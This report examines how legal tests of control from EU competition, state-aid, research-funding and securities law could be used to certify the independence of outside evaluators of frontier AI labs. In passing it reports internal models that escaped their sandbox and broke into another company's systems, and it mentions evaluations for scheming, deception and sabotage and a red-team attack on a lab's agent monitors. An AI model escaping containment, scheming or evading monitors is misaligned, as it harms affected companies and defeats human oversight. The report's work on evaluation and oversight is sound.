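# Legal tests of control and their use in certifying independent AI evaluators

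## Who evaluates AI labs, and what a certificate of independence has to show

A third-party AI evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a frontier AI company's models or reviews how the company manages the risks. Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose models, and the companies that build them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a few others) are usually called labs. Lawmakers increasingly want evaluators to be independent of the labs, and the labs say publicly that they want this too. The certifier is the public or private body that decides whether a particular evaluator qualifies as independent, and so far it has few criteria beyond the word itself.

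Competition authorities, state-aid officials, managers of EU research programmes and securities regulators have for decades had to decide whether one organisation controls another, and they have legal tests for doing so. How far those tests can help a certifier depends on what evaluators do, what ties they have to labs and what a certificate would have to show.

### What evaluators do, and who they are

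Evaluators are best known for testing models before release. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version and access to the raw chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers). Apollo Research, another evaluator, lists tests of the same model for strategic deception, covert scheming and sabotage in *Scheming research*, its online catalogue of work.

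Evaluators also review risk reports, in which labs assess how dangerous their own models are. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Some reviews cover several labs. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave access to internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

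Evaluators also investigate incidents. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices after internal models escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

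That investigation was also an early case of embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a lab with access close to an employee's. The first case was even smaller. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. By October, Anthropic had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

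METR is a non-profit, but other evaluators are for-profit companies. The consulting firm Accenture is building an evaluation practice with Anthropic, and the defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for its clients. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for audits of leading AI companies, would allow both non-profits and for-profit companies to act as auditors. University researchers and government institutes also publish evaluations.

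A government institute may have no commercial link to any lab and still lack the means to work alone. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 joint exercise in which Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model itself, so it is unclear whether Kenya could have repeated the exercise alone.

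### Why the lab usually sets the terms

An evaluator needs the unreleased model, the logs, and the staff who know where the problems are, and only the lab has these. Labs have good reasons to limit access to them. Some of the information would help attackers, some would help competitors, and an outsider working in the lab's offices will come across both kinds by accident.

Most of this access is also voluntary, although a few recent statutes have begun to require outside audits. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety policies provide for external evaluation "as appropriate". OpenAI promises it in its framework "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored that framework at 25% for replication of tests by third parties, largely because so much was left to the discretion of OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem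 with external testing* (2025) describes the company's practice as "inviting external experts", and the company can choose not to invite them.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that labs largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. OpenAI's embedded programme, announced in November 2026, gives an idea of how detailed this control can be. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access". According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one assessor must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee outside a pre-approved list, and a critic said that no assessor could read the company's internal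 Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Labs are mostly free to ignore the findings as well. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* covers 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 had no specific and proportionate company response on the public record. Some labs may have fixed problems without disclosing it, and the figure doesn't account for those fixes. Still, an evaluator that wants to be invited back has little leverage of its own.

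### Four ties between evaluators and labs

Company lawyers first look for links through shares and board seats, and a certifier should check these too. But a lab can matter a great deal to an evaluator without holding either, so the certifier should also check four other ties.

Funding is the obvious way a lab could influence its evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture to embed evaluators inside Anthropic, and that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

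Staff overlap means that the same people, or people close to them, are found at both labs and evaluators. In September 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. Labs and safety officials answer that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at a lab are well suited to testing its models. Both points are fair, and they are why a certifier can't simply ban staff overlap.

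An AI lab that gives an evaluator free compute is making a gift in kind. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier labs, but it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from companies it has assessed. Labs measure and bill the use of their models in tokens, which are small units of text, so free tokens are free testing capacity. They would not appear in METR's income as payments from labs.

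Preferential access is access that comes earlier, is more extensive or costs less than what others get. METR's employee-like position at Anthropic is an example, since most researchers who study Anthropic's models don't have comparable access. This access improves evaluations, but it also gives the evaluator something valuable that the lab can take away.

### Control, influence and dependence

A certificate of independence denies something, and there are at least three things it could deny.

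- Control is the power to determine another body's important decisions. A lab that can appoint most of an evaluator's board has it.
- Influence is the ability to affect those decisions without determining them. A lab whose comments on a draft carry weight has influence, even if the evaluator has the last word.
- Dependence is reliance on one funder, supplier or customer so heavy that losing it would threaten the evaluator's survival or its work.

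Suppose a non-profit evaluator is funded by foundation grants and has five trustees, none chosen by a lab. It runs all its tests on free usage from one lab, which can withdraw it on thirty days' notice, and it shows that lab every draft. The lab does not control the evaluator, because it cannot outvote the trustees or dismiss the director. But it has influence, because the staff will think hard before rejecting its comments, and the evaluator depends on it, because the testing would stop without the free usage. A certificate reading "not controlled by any lab" would be true, but most readers would think it also ruled out influence and dependence.

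An evaluator can depend on a lab without the lab having influence over it. If the lab had signed an irrevocable five-year contract for the same usage, the evaluator would rely on the lab just as heavily, but the lab could not end the arrangement until the contract came up for renewal. Adan and colleagues apply this distinction when they code evaluation projects. They count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource, because the funder cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period, and count credits from a provider as only partly the evaluator's own.

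Labs and their critics use "independence" to cover several things at once. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. That standard is demanding, and operational independence is hard to reconcile with embedding, since an embedded evaluator can work only as long as the lab allows them access. Engineers at NASA have long distinguished between kinds of independence. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that the agency has a separate team check software whose failure could endanger astronauts, and gives that team its own managers and budget because it considers one kind of independence insufficient.

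### Power, its use, and bias

Control and influence are powers that a lab can hold without using. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol before it was published. This requirement gave OpenAI power over the publication, and would have done so even if both teams had approved the draft unchanged.

Anthropic used a power of this kind in November 2026. It had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI is speeding up the company's own research, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions do not by themselves show that the report is biased. METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential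 information that could help other developers. Outside readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed the evidence that would settle it.

A third matter is bias, which means that a report's conclusions lean away from what the evidence supports. Bias can arise even when nobody exercises power over the evaluator. Adan and colleagues draw on an argument by the researcher Meredith Whittaker that people who rely on industry infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might cost them future access, even if no one censors them. Bias can also come from close working relationships. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, who said that putting auditors to work alongside lab staff was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". These are arguments about incentives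 and habits rather than measurements of slanted reports, and some cases point the other way. For example, METR published its partial disagreement in its review of Anthropic's risk report, although Anthropic also held redaction rights over that review.

A certifier has to decide before the evaluator has written most of its reports, so it can check the contract to see who may block publication, but it can't check those future reports for bias. A certificate will therefore mostly describe other parties' power over the evaluator and its dependence on them. Some evaluators that would have reported honestly will fail on these grounds. Finding actual bias takes other tools, such as having a second evaluator repeat the tests.

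### What the legal tests are for

Competition authorities assess control differently when they review mergers and when they attribute fines. In merger review, they want to know whether a deal will bring two businesses under common direction and so weaken competition. In the EU, the *possibility* of exercising decisive influence over a company is enough, and the UK authority can intervene at the lower level of material influence. When a subsidiary has joined a cartel, the European Commission can fine the parent too, but only if the parent *actually exercised* decisive influence, which the EU courts presume where it owns all or nearly all of the shares. Merger review also starts from a transaction, so a lab that slowly becomes an evaluator's only source of compute may never trigger it.

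EU state-aid rules cap small subsidies per recipient and treat small firms more generously. A large group could get around both rules by applying through several small companies, so officials treat linked enterprises as one. They identify links mostly by formal criteria, such as a majority of votes, a right to appoint most of the board, or dominant influence under a contract. These criteria are quick to apply and hard to dispute. Under them, an evaluator that gets nine tenths of its income from one lab would normally count as a separate enterprise if the payments give the lab no rights over it.

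The EU's research programmes test independence and control for different reasons. A standard consortium must contain organisations that are independent of each other, so that one group cannot pose as several partners. For sensitive projects, the Commission can also exclude applicants controlled from certain non-EU countries, to protect security and strategic technology. Because this second check concerns the controller's location, a French evaluator wholly owned by a French lab could pass it.

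Securities regulators protect investors, who need to know who really directs a company and who answers for its conduct. US securities law therefore defines control broadly, as the power to direct management and policies through votes, by contract or otherwise. It also covers the closest equivalent of an AI evaluator, the financial auditor, who is an outsider paid by the company being audited. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the independence rules for auditors as a precedent. But a listed company must have its accounts audited, and an auditor who cannot get the records can refuse to give a clean opinion. Most labs, by contrast, can still decline to be evaluated.

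None of these tests was written for AI evaluators, so a certifier who uses one is drawing an analogy. Each time, the certifier has to show that the reason for worrying about a tie in the test's home field also holds between a lab and an evaluator. This is easy for some rules, such as the merger-control rule on the power to replace a director, but other tests need adapting first. When merger officials look for control, they consider strategic decisions about the budget, the business plan, major investments and the choice of senior managers. The most important decisions for an evaluator are what to test, how to test it and whether to publish, and a lab could hold a veto over publication without having a say in any of the decisions merger officials consider.

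## What existing rules require of an independent evaluator

Tests from competition, state-aid and securities law help a certifier only if the certifier knows what standard an evaluator has to meet. As of December 2026, that standard could come from the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, a few US state laws, a White House agreement with the labs, or texts that evaluators themselves have published. Nearly all of these use the word "independent", but they differ on whom an evaluator must be independent of. Some let the lab pick its own evaluator without anyone else's approval.

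### Evaluators that labs hire under EU law

The AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models are capable enough to cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk. Article 55(1)(b) requires these companies to assess and mitigate that risk, but it doesn't mention outside evaluators. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does, and companies can voluntarily sign and follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to bring in qualified independent external evaluators as well as testing their models themselves. They can skip this step if a model is at least about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none.

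That last exception is a reason not to make the standard for independence extremely strict. If hardly any evaluator qualifies, a lab can search, find nobody and go ahead without an outside test.

The lab chooses and hires the evaluator. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, judges whether the lab has complied with the Act, so it assesses the evaluator only indirectly. It now wants to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and to explain its scoring to labs and evaluators. In June, the Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on what evaluators should have to show when a lab engages them. Experts from 19 organisations discussed a proposal from the Office at the workshop on 15 July. In October, the Office published a report on the meeting.

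The page that presents this report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, has the clearest wording of the standard so far. Evaluators should be free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence". (The provider is the lab.)

This wording requires freedom from influence, not only from control, so an evaluator can fail even if no lab can give it orders. A certifier can check for managerial and financial influence fairly easily by reading the evaluator's appointment rules and accounts. Operational influence is harder to define, because counting every form of reliance on a lab would disqualify everyone who tests unreleased models. All of them rely on the lab for access to the model, and many also rely on its compute or on explanations from its staff.

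A scoring system avoids the problem, because an evaluator can lose points for using a lab's compute and still qualify. But if expertise and independence count toward a single total, a very skilled evaluator could qualify despite depending heavily on the lab. A certifier that uses scores should set a separate minimum for independence.

According to the European Commission, workshop participants gave the proposal positive feedback, raised concerns, and suggested clarifications to the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office answered them in writing and describes its answers as current views that may change as the field develops. The proposal is therefore good evidence of the regulator's thinking, but it doesn't yet bind labs or evaluators.

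### Experts whom the European Commission appoints

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can also evaluate a model itself when a lab has supplied too little information to show whether it complies, or when the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. They must meet the criteria that Article 68(2) sets for the Act's scientific panel, including independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The July workshop did not cover these experts, so the EU has separate standards for evaluators that labs hire and those that the Commission appoints.

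Requiring independence from "any provider" excludes more evaluators than requiring independence from "the provider". An evaluator that earns half its income from one lab and wants to test the models of a second, with which it has no dealings, has a good case for being independent of the second lab but is clearly not independent of every provider. The broader wording makes sense when a few rival labs dominate the market, because an evaluator that depends on one of them for income could gain by judging the others harshly. But it also excludes many of the most experienced people, since they got that experience by working with labs.

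In March 2026 the Commission published a draft regulation with more detailed criteria for the experts it appoints. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) says the criteria cover shared ownership, governance, management, personnel and resources, as well as contracts over the previous 12 months. This draft is the official text closest to the tests that company lawyers use. But the Commission would only have to take the criteria "into account", so an official could consider the fact that a lab owns 30% of an expert's firm and still appoint the expert.

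Uuk heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. He objects that the focus on formal contracts leaves out research funding, arrangements for computing access, seats on advisory boards and "institutional dependencies". He also points out that the draft does not require experts to declare conflicts of interest, although the Commission's own rules for the scientific panel do. The EU's food safety authority has its experts declare their interests from the previous five years, including research funding. The authority and the EU's medicines agency both publish such declarations.

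Uuk would bar appointed experts from having any current tie to any provider of general-purpose models, and would extend this to the current interests of close relatives. Experts would have to publish declarations covering three years. The Commission would have to end an appointment if the expert's independence was compromised or "reasonably perceived to be compromised". Until August 2028, however, he would let people come straight from a lab, because there are so few qualified candidates.

 

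Under Article 2(1) of the draft, the Commission can demand access to a model's weights, the infrastructure it runs on and everything the lab's own employees can use. It can also make the lab switch off any logging that would let the lab follow the evaluation. An expert with these powers doesn't need the lab's invitation, so the lab can't punish an unwelcome finding by cutting off that evaluation. The same expert may still need the lab's goodwill for other projects, and Uuk's objection about computing access still applies to those.

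### US state laws and federal bills

American legislators mostly use the term independent verification organisation (IVO) for an evaluator that a public authority has licensed or designated. Kalkar and colleagues note that the criteria for IVOs are not fully established and differ between the states and the federal government.

California was the first state to pass a framework for independent verification organisations (IVOs), with SB 813 in September 2026. According to Kalkar and colleagues, an organisation seeking designation as an IVO must show the state's Government Operations Agency that it has "expertise, independence, and documented methods" for evaluating AI. Would-be IVOs need the designation by 2028, but no lab has to hire one. A companion measure, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

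SB 813 requires the applicant to demonstrate its independence, whereas in merger control the authority must show that control exists before it can act on it. A certifier in California's position can therefore refuse an applicant that won't produce its contracts with labs, without proving what the contracts contain. But the phrase in the statute doesn't settle what counts as a sufficient demonstration. It is harder for an applicant to show that no lab affects its choice of tests than to show that no lab owns its shares.

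Under Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, large frontier developers must undergo annual catastrophic-risk audits by independent third parties from 2028. If California designates an evaluator that a lab can influence, it misleads the people who rely on the designation. Wrongly accepting such an evaluator in Illinois would let the lab use the evaluator's report to meet its legal duty to be audited.

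Connecticut's HB 5222, from May 2026, created a pilot scheme in which the state picks at most five IVOs to check AI systems against its risk standards. Virginia has so far only asked a state commission to study whether IVOs would be feasible and useful. An Ohio bill, HB 628, would create a voluntary licence for organisations that demonstrate their independence from the AI industry. This test is much broader than independence from the lab under evaluation. A consulting firm with a large contract from one lab might count as independent when evaluating any other lab but still fail Ohio's test.

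Congress has two proposals, neither of which is law. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June, has a subtitle on independent verification. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, the main licensing authority for IVOs that assess frontier models for catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill from July, would have IVOs licensed by the Department of Commerce assess large developers every six months.

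Both proposals would have a public body decide whether an evaluator is independent. This is an advantage over letting the lab decide, but the body would still need criteria. According to Kalkar and colleagues, many of the state and federal measures acknowledge that standards for IVOs are lacking and rely instead on existing federal, state and international guidance.

### The White House accord

The labs will have to choose auditors well before most of these rules take effect. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a two-page accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of oversight:

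- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all the others

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Duball describes it as a self-regulatory framework in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

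The original accord had no dates, but in early December the six companies agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for the independent board committee to meet by the same day. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

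Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that the accord leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so she would presumably benefit if accreditation became the norm. Her point is still a good one, because two labs could both keep their promise even if one hired an evaluator with no other links to the lab and the other hired a firm that gets most of its revenue from the lab.

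Desai also describes the conflict that arises when an audit firm reviews controls it helped to design. This conflict has little to do with ownership or money. The accord's timetable makes it more likely, because the labs are due to hire auditors a month before their minimum standards have to be in place. A lab could reasonably ask its new auditor for advice on those standards, and the auditor would then have to assess a system it helped build. A certifier should ask every applicant what advice it has given the lab.

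The timing will also cause trouble for later certifiers. By California's designation deadline in 2028, the labs may have worked with their chosen auditors for more than a year. If a certifier then finds an auditor too close to its lab, it will have to disrupt an existing arrangement, which is harder than refusing a new auditor.

### Evaluators who work inside a lab

Evaluators and researchers have proposed stricter terms for embedded evaluation. More than 100 people have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, a September 2026 open letter. Under its first condition, frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators they embed. The evaluators should have no other "significant commercial business" with these companies and should accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings. They should keep full editorial control, and disclose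 and mitigate potential conflicts of interest.

These terms are more concrete than "independent", and because they refer to frontier AI companies in general, an evaluator can't avoid them by pointing out that its business is with a different lab. The letter still leaves a certifier to decide whether a 5% shareholding amounts to ownership, whether one board seat out of seven amounts to governing, and how much business is significant. Merger control and company law have answers to the first two questions, but somebody has to choose a threshold for the third.

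A fixed fee from the lab satisfies the ban on contingent pay if it is the same whatever the evaluator finds. But the lab can respond to an unflattering report by hiring someone else next year, and the evaluator knows this when it writes the report. The letter's fourth condition addresses this problem by requiring that evaluators have protection from retaliation, including litigation, and funding they can count on even after they have criticised a lab. Pooled funding is one way to provide it.

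The signatories also want evaluators to be able to publish their findings and evidence. A lab could ask only for temporary redactions, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment might protect such interests, but they would also have to expire.

The fifth condition is access equal to that of a lab's own highly privileged employees. This is in tension with the AI Office's wording, because an embedded evaluator depends on the lab operationally. The letter allows this dependence but restricts what the lab can do with it. If the lab can't retaliate, hold back the report for long or decide whether the funding continues, the evaluator's reliance on it gives it much less influence. This is more workable than banning operational dependence, which would rule out embedding.

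The letter does not specifically address free compute or staff who move between labs and evaluators, beyond the general duty to disclose conflicts. Several signatories run or work for evaluators, including Transluce, FAR.AI and METR, so they have an interest in conditions their own organisations can meet. The AI Evaluator Forum presents its December 2025 standard, AEF-1, as an example of how to put such terms into a standard, and counts METR's *Frontier Risk Report* among the early adoptions.

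The AI Office is considering the same questions. In November 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* announced a January 2027 online workshop on embedded evaluation. The Office wants proposals on what access evaluators should have, what they may publish, and on what grounds and for how long a lab may redact or delay a report. It also asks who could grade embedded evaluators, and whether they need extra safeguards such as cooling-off periods and the rotation of individual staff.

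### Which ties the rules cover

The non-profit evaluator described earlier, which runs all its tests on one lab's free usage, would probably meet the open letter's criteria on ownership, business and pay. The AI Office's wording would require it to explain why the free usage is not operational influence, and Uuk's proposal would bar the Commission from appointing it. Under the White House accord, the lab could hire it and call it independent.

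The table compares the main instruments on the four ties and has a separate column for ownership and governance. Its entries for the American laws and bills follow the summary by Kalkar and colleagues. In those entries, "general" means that Kalkar and colleagues mention independence or licensing without naming that tie.

| Instrument and status in December 2026 | Ownership and governance | Funding | Staff overlap | Compute | Preferential access |
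|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office scoring proposal (not binding) | Managerial influence | Financial influence | Cooling-off and rotation under discussion for embedded evaluators | Possibly operational influence | Possibly operational influence |
| Draft EU regulation on appointed experts (March 2026 text) | Shared ownership, governance and management | Contracts in the past 12 months; research funding left out | Shared personnel | Shared resources; computing access left out | Commission can compel access |
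| California SB 813 (enacted) | General | General | General | General | General |
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted, audits from 2028) | General | General | General | General | General |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (enacted, pilot) | General | General | General | General | General |
| FRONTIER AI Act (bill) | General | General | General | General | General |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |
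| AI Evaluator Forum letter (voluntary) | No ownership or governance by labs | No other significant business or contingent pay | Only the general duty to disclose conflicts | Only the general duty to disclose conflicts | Employee-level access, with protection from retaliation |

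## Tracing who owns the evaluator

Ownership is usually the easiest tie to check, because companies keep records of their shareholders. A certifier lists everyone who holds the evaluator's shares or votes, then lists who owns those holders, and continues upward until it reaches a lab, a person or an owner it can't trace further. EU officials trace ownership this way for both research funding and state aid, but the two fields often produce different answers for the same chain of owners.

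### Independence and control in EU research funding

According to the European Parliament's *Horizon 2020 Framework Programme for research and innovation 2014-2020*, a standard project under the EU's previous research programme needed at least three organisations from three different countries, all independent of each other. Article 8 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1290/2013* (2013) treated two organisations as independent if neither controlled the other, directly or indirectly, and nobody else controlled both. Control meant holding more than half of an organisation's shares or votes, or having the power to take its decisions, in law or in fact. The Horizon Europe regulation replaced these rules in 2021, but a standard consortium still needs three independent organisations.

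Certifiers can easily overlook a third party that controls both the evaluator and a lab. Suppose an investor owns 70% of an evaluator and 60% of a lab. The lab owns nothing in the evaluator, so a certifier who looks only for labs among the evaluator's owners will find none. When an ownership chain ends with a person or a fund, the certifier should also check what else that owner controls.

The EU uses a more thorough procedure, the ownership control assessment, for sensitive projects. It applies to restricted calls in Horizon Europe, the Digital Europe programme and the European Defence Fund. These calls are funding rounds that limit participation by organisations under certain foreign control. EUDIS's *Guidelines on FSTP implementation* (2026), written for an EU defence innovation scheme, still include the assessment as a step in choosing whom to fund.

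*Ownership control assessment* (Tsocheva, 2023), a tutorial for applicants to the defence fund, uses the same test of control as EU merger review, under which the possibility of decisive influence is enough. Officials examine every layer of owners up to the ultimate owners, who are always natural persons unless a public body is at the top. At each layer, they find out which body takes the strategic decisions, how its members are chosen and what majority it needs. A minority shareholder can have control if it can block those decisions.

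A certifier can replace "ineligible country" with "frontier AI lab" and keep most of the method.

Sometimes an evaluator's owners can't all be identified. A company on a stock exchange, for example, may have thousands of shareholders whose names nobody has collected. In that case, *Criteria for assessment of participating conditions*, from the EU's space agency (EUSPA), requires the applicant's legal representative to make sure that no unknown shareholder could exercise decisive influence, alone or together with others. The applicant doesn't have to name every small shareholder. The same approach would suit an evaluator whose investors include a fund that won't name its backers. The backers hardly matter if the fund owns 3% and has no special rights, but if it owns 55%, the certifier should refuse to certify until it knows who they are.

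### What the ownership declaration covers

Applicants for restricted EU funding calls first assess their own ownership and control using the European Commission's *Ownership control declaration* (2022). Officials can ask for documents to support the answers. A certifier could adapt the declaration's five headings.

Under ownership, applicants list everyone who holds at least 5% of the capital or votes, directly or indirectly. Shareholders with a voting agreement count together, so two with 3% each must be listed. Applicants also report owners with certain special rights, such as a right to veto share transfers or to buy more shares, and draw a chart of all the layers up to the ultimate owners. The 5% threshold determines who must be listed, not whether any of them has control.

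Under governance, applicants describe their decision-making bodies, how people are appointed to them, and the majority and quorum needed for decisions. They provide the same information for every company in the chain that holds 5% or more. Listed companies also supply the minutes of their last three shareholder meetings. The minutes are useful partly because they show turnout. If shareholders with only 55% of the votes usually attend, someone with 30% has more than half of the votes present and can pass ordinary resolutions alone.

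The heading on commercial links covers only those suppliers and customers whose relationship with the applicant is very long-term and gives them about as much control over its management and resources as owning the company would. One example on the form is a very important long-term supply agreement combined with structural links.

The condition on duration makes sense for merger-style control, since a short contract rarely lets a supplier run a company, but it can have the wrong effect for an evaluator. The non-profit described earlier, which gets free usage that a lab can withdraw on thirty days' notice, would not have to report that arrangement as a commercial link, because the notice is so short. A certifier should drop this condition and have applicants report important contracts of any length, along with their notice periods.

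Under financial links, applicants name any party they depend on financially if that dependence could let the party "obtain concessions in strategic business areas". This is closer to what a certifier needs, because a funder can obtain concessions without running the organisation. The certifier would only have to count testing and publication as strategic areas.

The last heading covers any other source of control, but only if it gives as much control over management and resources as ownership would. A lab's veto over one evaluation report would probably fall short of that, so anyone adapting the form for evaluators should add a separate heading for power over reports.

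Applicants then declare in a signed statement whether an ineligible country or entity controls them. A false declaration can lead to rejection, loss of the grant and administrative sanctions.

### Partner and linked enterprises in state-aid law

State-aid officials use the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 6 May 2003* to decide which firms count as small or medium-sized. It sorts firms into three types by their relationships with other firms.

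- Two firms are *linked* if one has a majority of the votes in the other, can appoint or remove most of its board, or has a right to dominant influence under a contract or the other firm's statutes. They are also linked if one controls a majority of the votes alone through an agreement with other shareholders.
- Two firms are *partners* if one holds at least 25% of the capital or votes of the other, and they are not linked.
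- A firm is *autonomous* if it has no partners and no links.

To calculate its size, a firm adds all the staff and turnover of its linked enterprises to its own. For a partner enterprise, it adds only the percentage that matches the shareholding.

Splitting a stake among several companies doesn't necessarily avoid these rules. The European Commission's *User guide to the SME Definition* (2020) gives an example in which three investors each own 20% of a firm, less than the 25% at which it would stop counting as autonomous. One of the investors owns 70% of another, which owns 60% of the third. The three therefore count as a single group with 60% of the firm, and the firm is linked to all of them. A certifier would need the same rule to deal with a lab that invested in an evaluator through three subsidiaries.

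Universities, non-profit research centres, venture capital companies and some other investors can own between 25% and 50% of a firm without counting as its partners, provided they are not linked to it. The Commission made these exceptions to encourage investment in small companies, which is a poor reason to use them when certifying evaluators. A university that owns 40% of an evaluator could also have a large research contract with a lab, and a certifier would want to know about both. A lab that invests in start-ups would not benefit from the venture capital exception, because the guide treats companies as ordinary ones if investing is only a sideline.

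#### People who act together

Firms can also be linked through a person, or through several people acting jointly, if the firms operate at least partly in the same or adjacent markets. The EU's Court of Justice decided the leading case, *HaTeFo* (C-110/13), in February 2014. Lexxion's *SMEs Linked through Natural Persons* describes the facts.

One man owned 24.8% of HaTeFo, a maker of plastic foils and tubes. His wife owned 62.8% and a colleague owned 12.4%. The man and his mother each owned half of another company, X, and he and the colleague managed both companies. Nobody had a majority in both, so someone who compared only shareholdings would have found two separate firms.

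In practice, X took all of HaTeFo's orders, did its research and development, and was the only one of the two with a presence on the market. HaTeFo also used one of X's bank accounts. The Court held that firms can be linked even if they meet none of the formal criteria, when people acting jointly make them a single economic unit. It is enough that these people work together to influence the firms' commercial decisions so that the firms are no longer economically independent. They don't need a contract with each other, and nobody has to prove that they meant to get around the rules.

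This reasoning would help a certifier if, for example, a lab's majority owner were married to an evaluator's majority owner. According to the European Commission, past decisions have treated family links as enough to conclude that people act jointly. But the Court also relied on how the companies operated. A certifier should do the same, since spouses can run unrelated businesses and many people in AI know each other. Shared staff, shared accounts and one company doing most of the other's work would be much stronger evidence than the marriage alone.

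#### The single undertaking

The rules on small subsidies, known as *de minimis* aid, use a narrower version of the test. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/2831* (2023) limits the aid a single undertaking can receive from a member state to €300,000 over any three years. It defines a single undertaking by the same four criteria as linked enterprises, including links through intermediate companies. But it has no partner category and leaves out links through people.

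The Commission acknowledges in the regulation's preamble that the Court of Justice treats all entities under the same legal or de facto control as one undertaking, but it chose an exhaustive list of criteria to provide legal certainty and reduce paperwork. That is reasonable when a national office has to approve thousands of small grants. A certifier will deal with far fewer evaluators and can examine the facts of each one.

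### Following a chain with an intermediate company

Suppose a lab owns 30% of a holding company, and the holding company owns 60% of an evaluator. Shares and votes match at both levels. Multiplying the two percentages gives the lab an 18% interest in the evaluator:

0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18

This figure is the lab's share of the profits, if both companies pay all of them out. It is a poor measure of power, because whoever controls the holding company can use its 60% to win every ordinary vote at the evaluator. If the lab owned 51% of the holding company, its interest by multiplication would still be only 30.6%, but it would control the evaluator.

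Now suppose a founder of the evaluator owns another 25% of the holding company and signs an agreement to vote as the lab directs. The lab then controls 55% of the holding company's votes, although its share of the profits is still 18%.

| Rule | Lab owns 30% of the holding company | Founder with 25% must also vote as the lab directs |
|---|---|---|
| Article 8 of the 2013 research rules | Evaluator is independent of the lab, unless the lab in fact takes the holding company's decisions | Not independent |
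| Ownership control assessment | Depends on who owns the other 70%, and on any vetoes | Lab has control |
| Linked and partner enterprises | Lab is a partner of the holding company, so 30% of its staff and turnover count toward the evaluator's size | Lab and evaluator are linked, so all of the lab's staff and turnover count |
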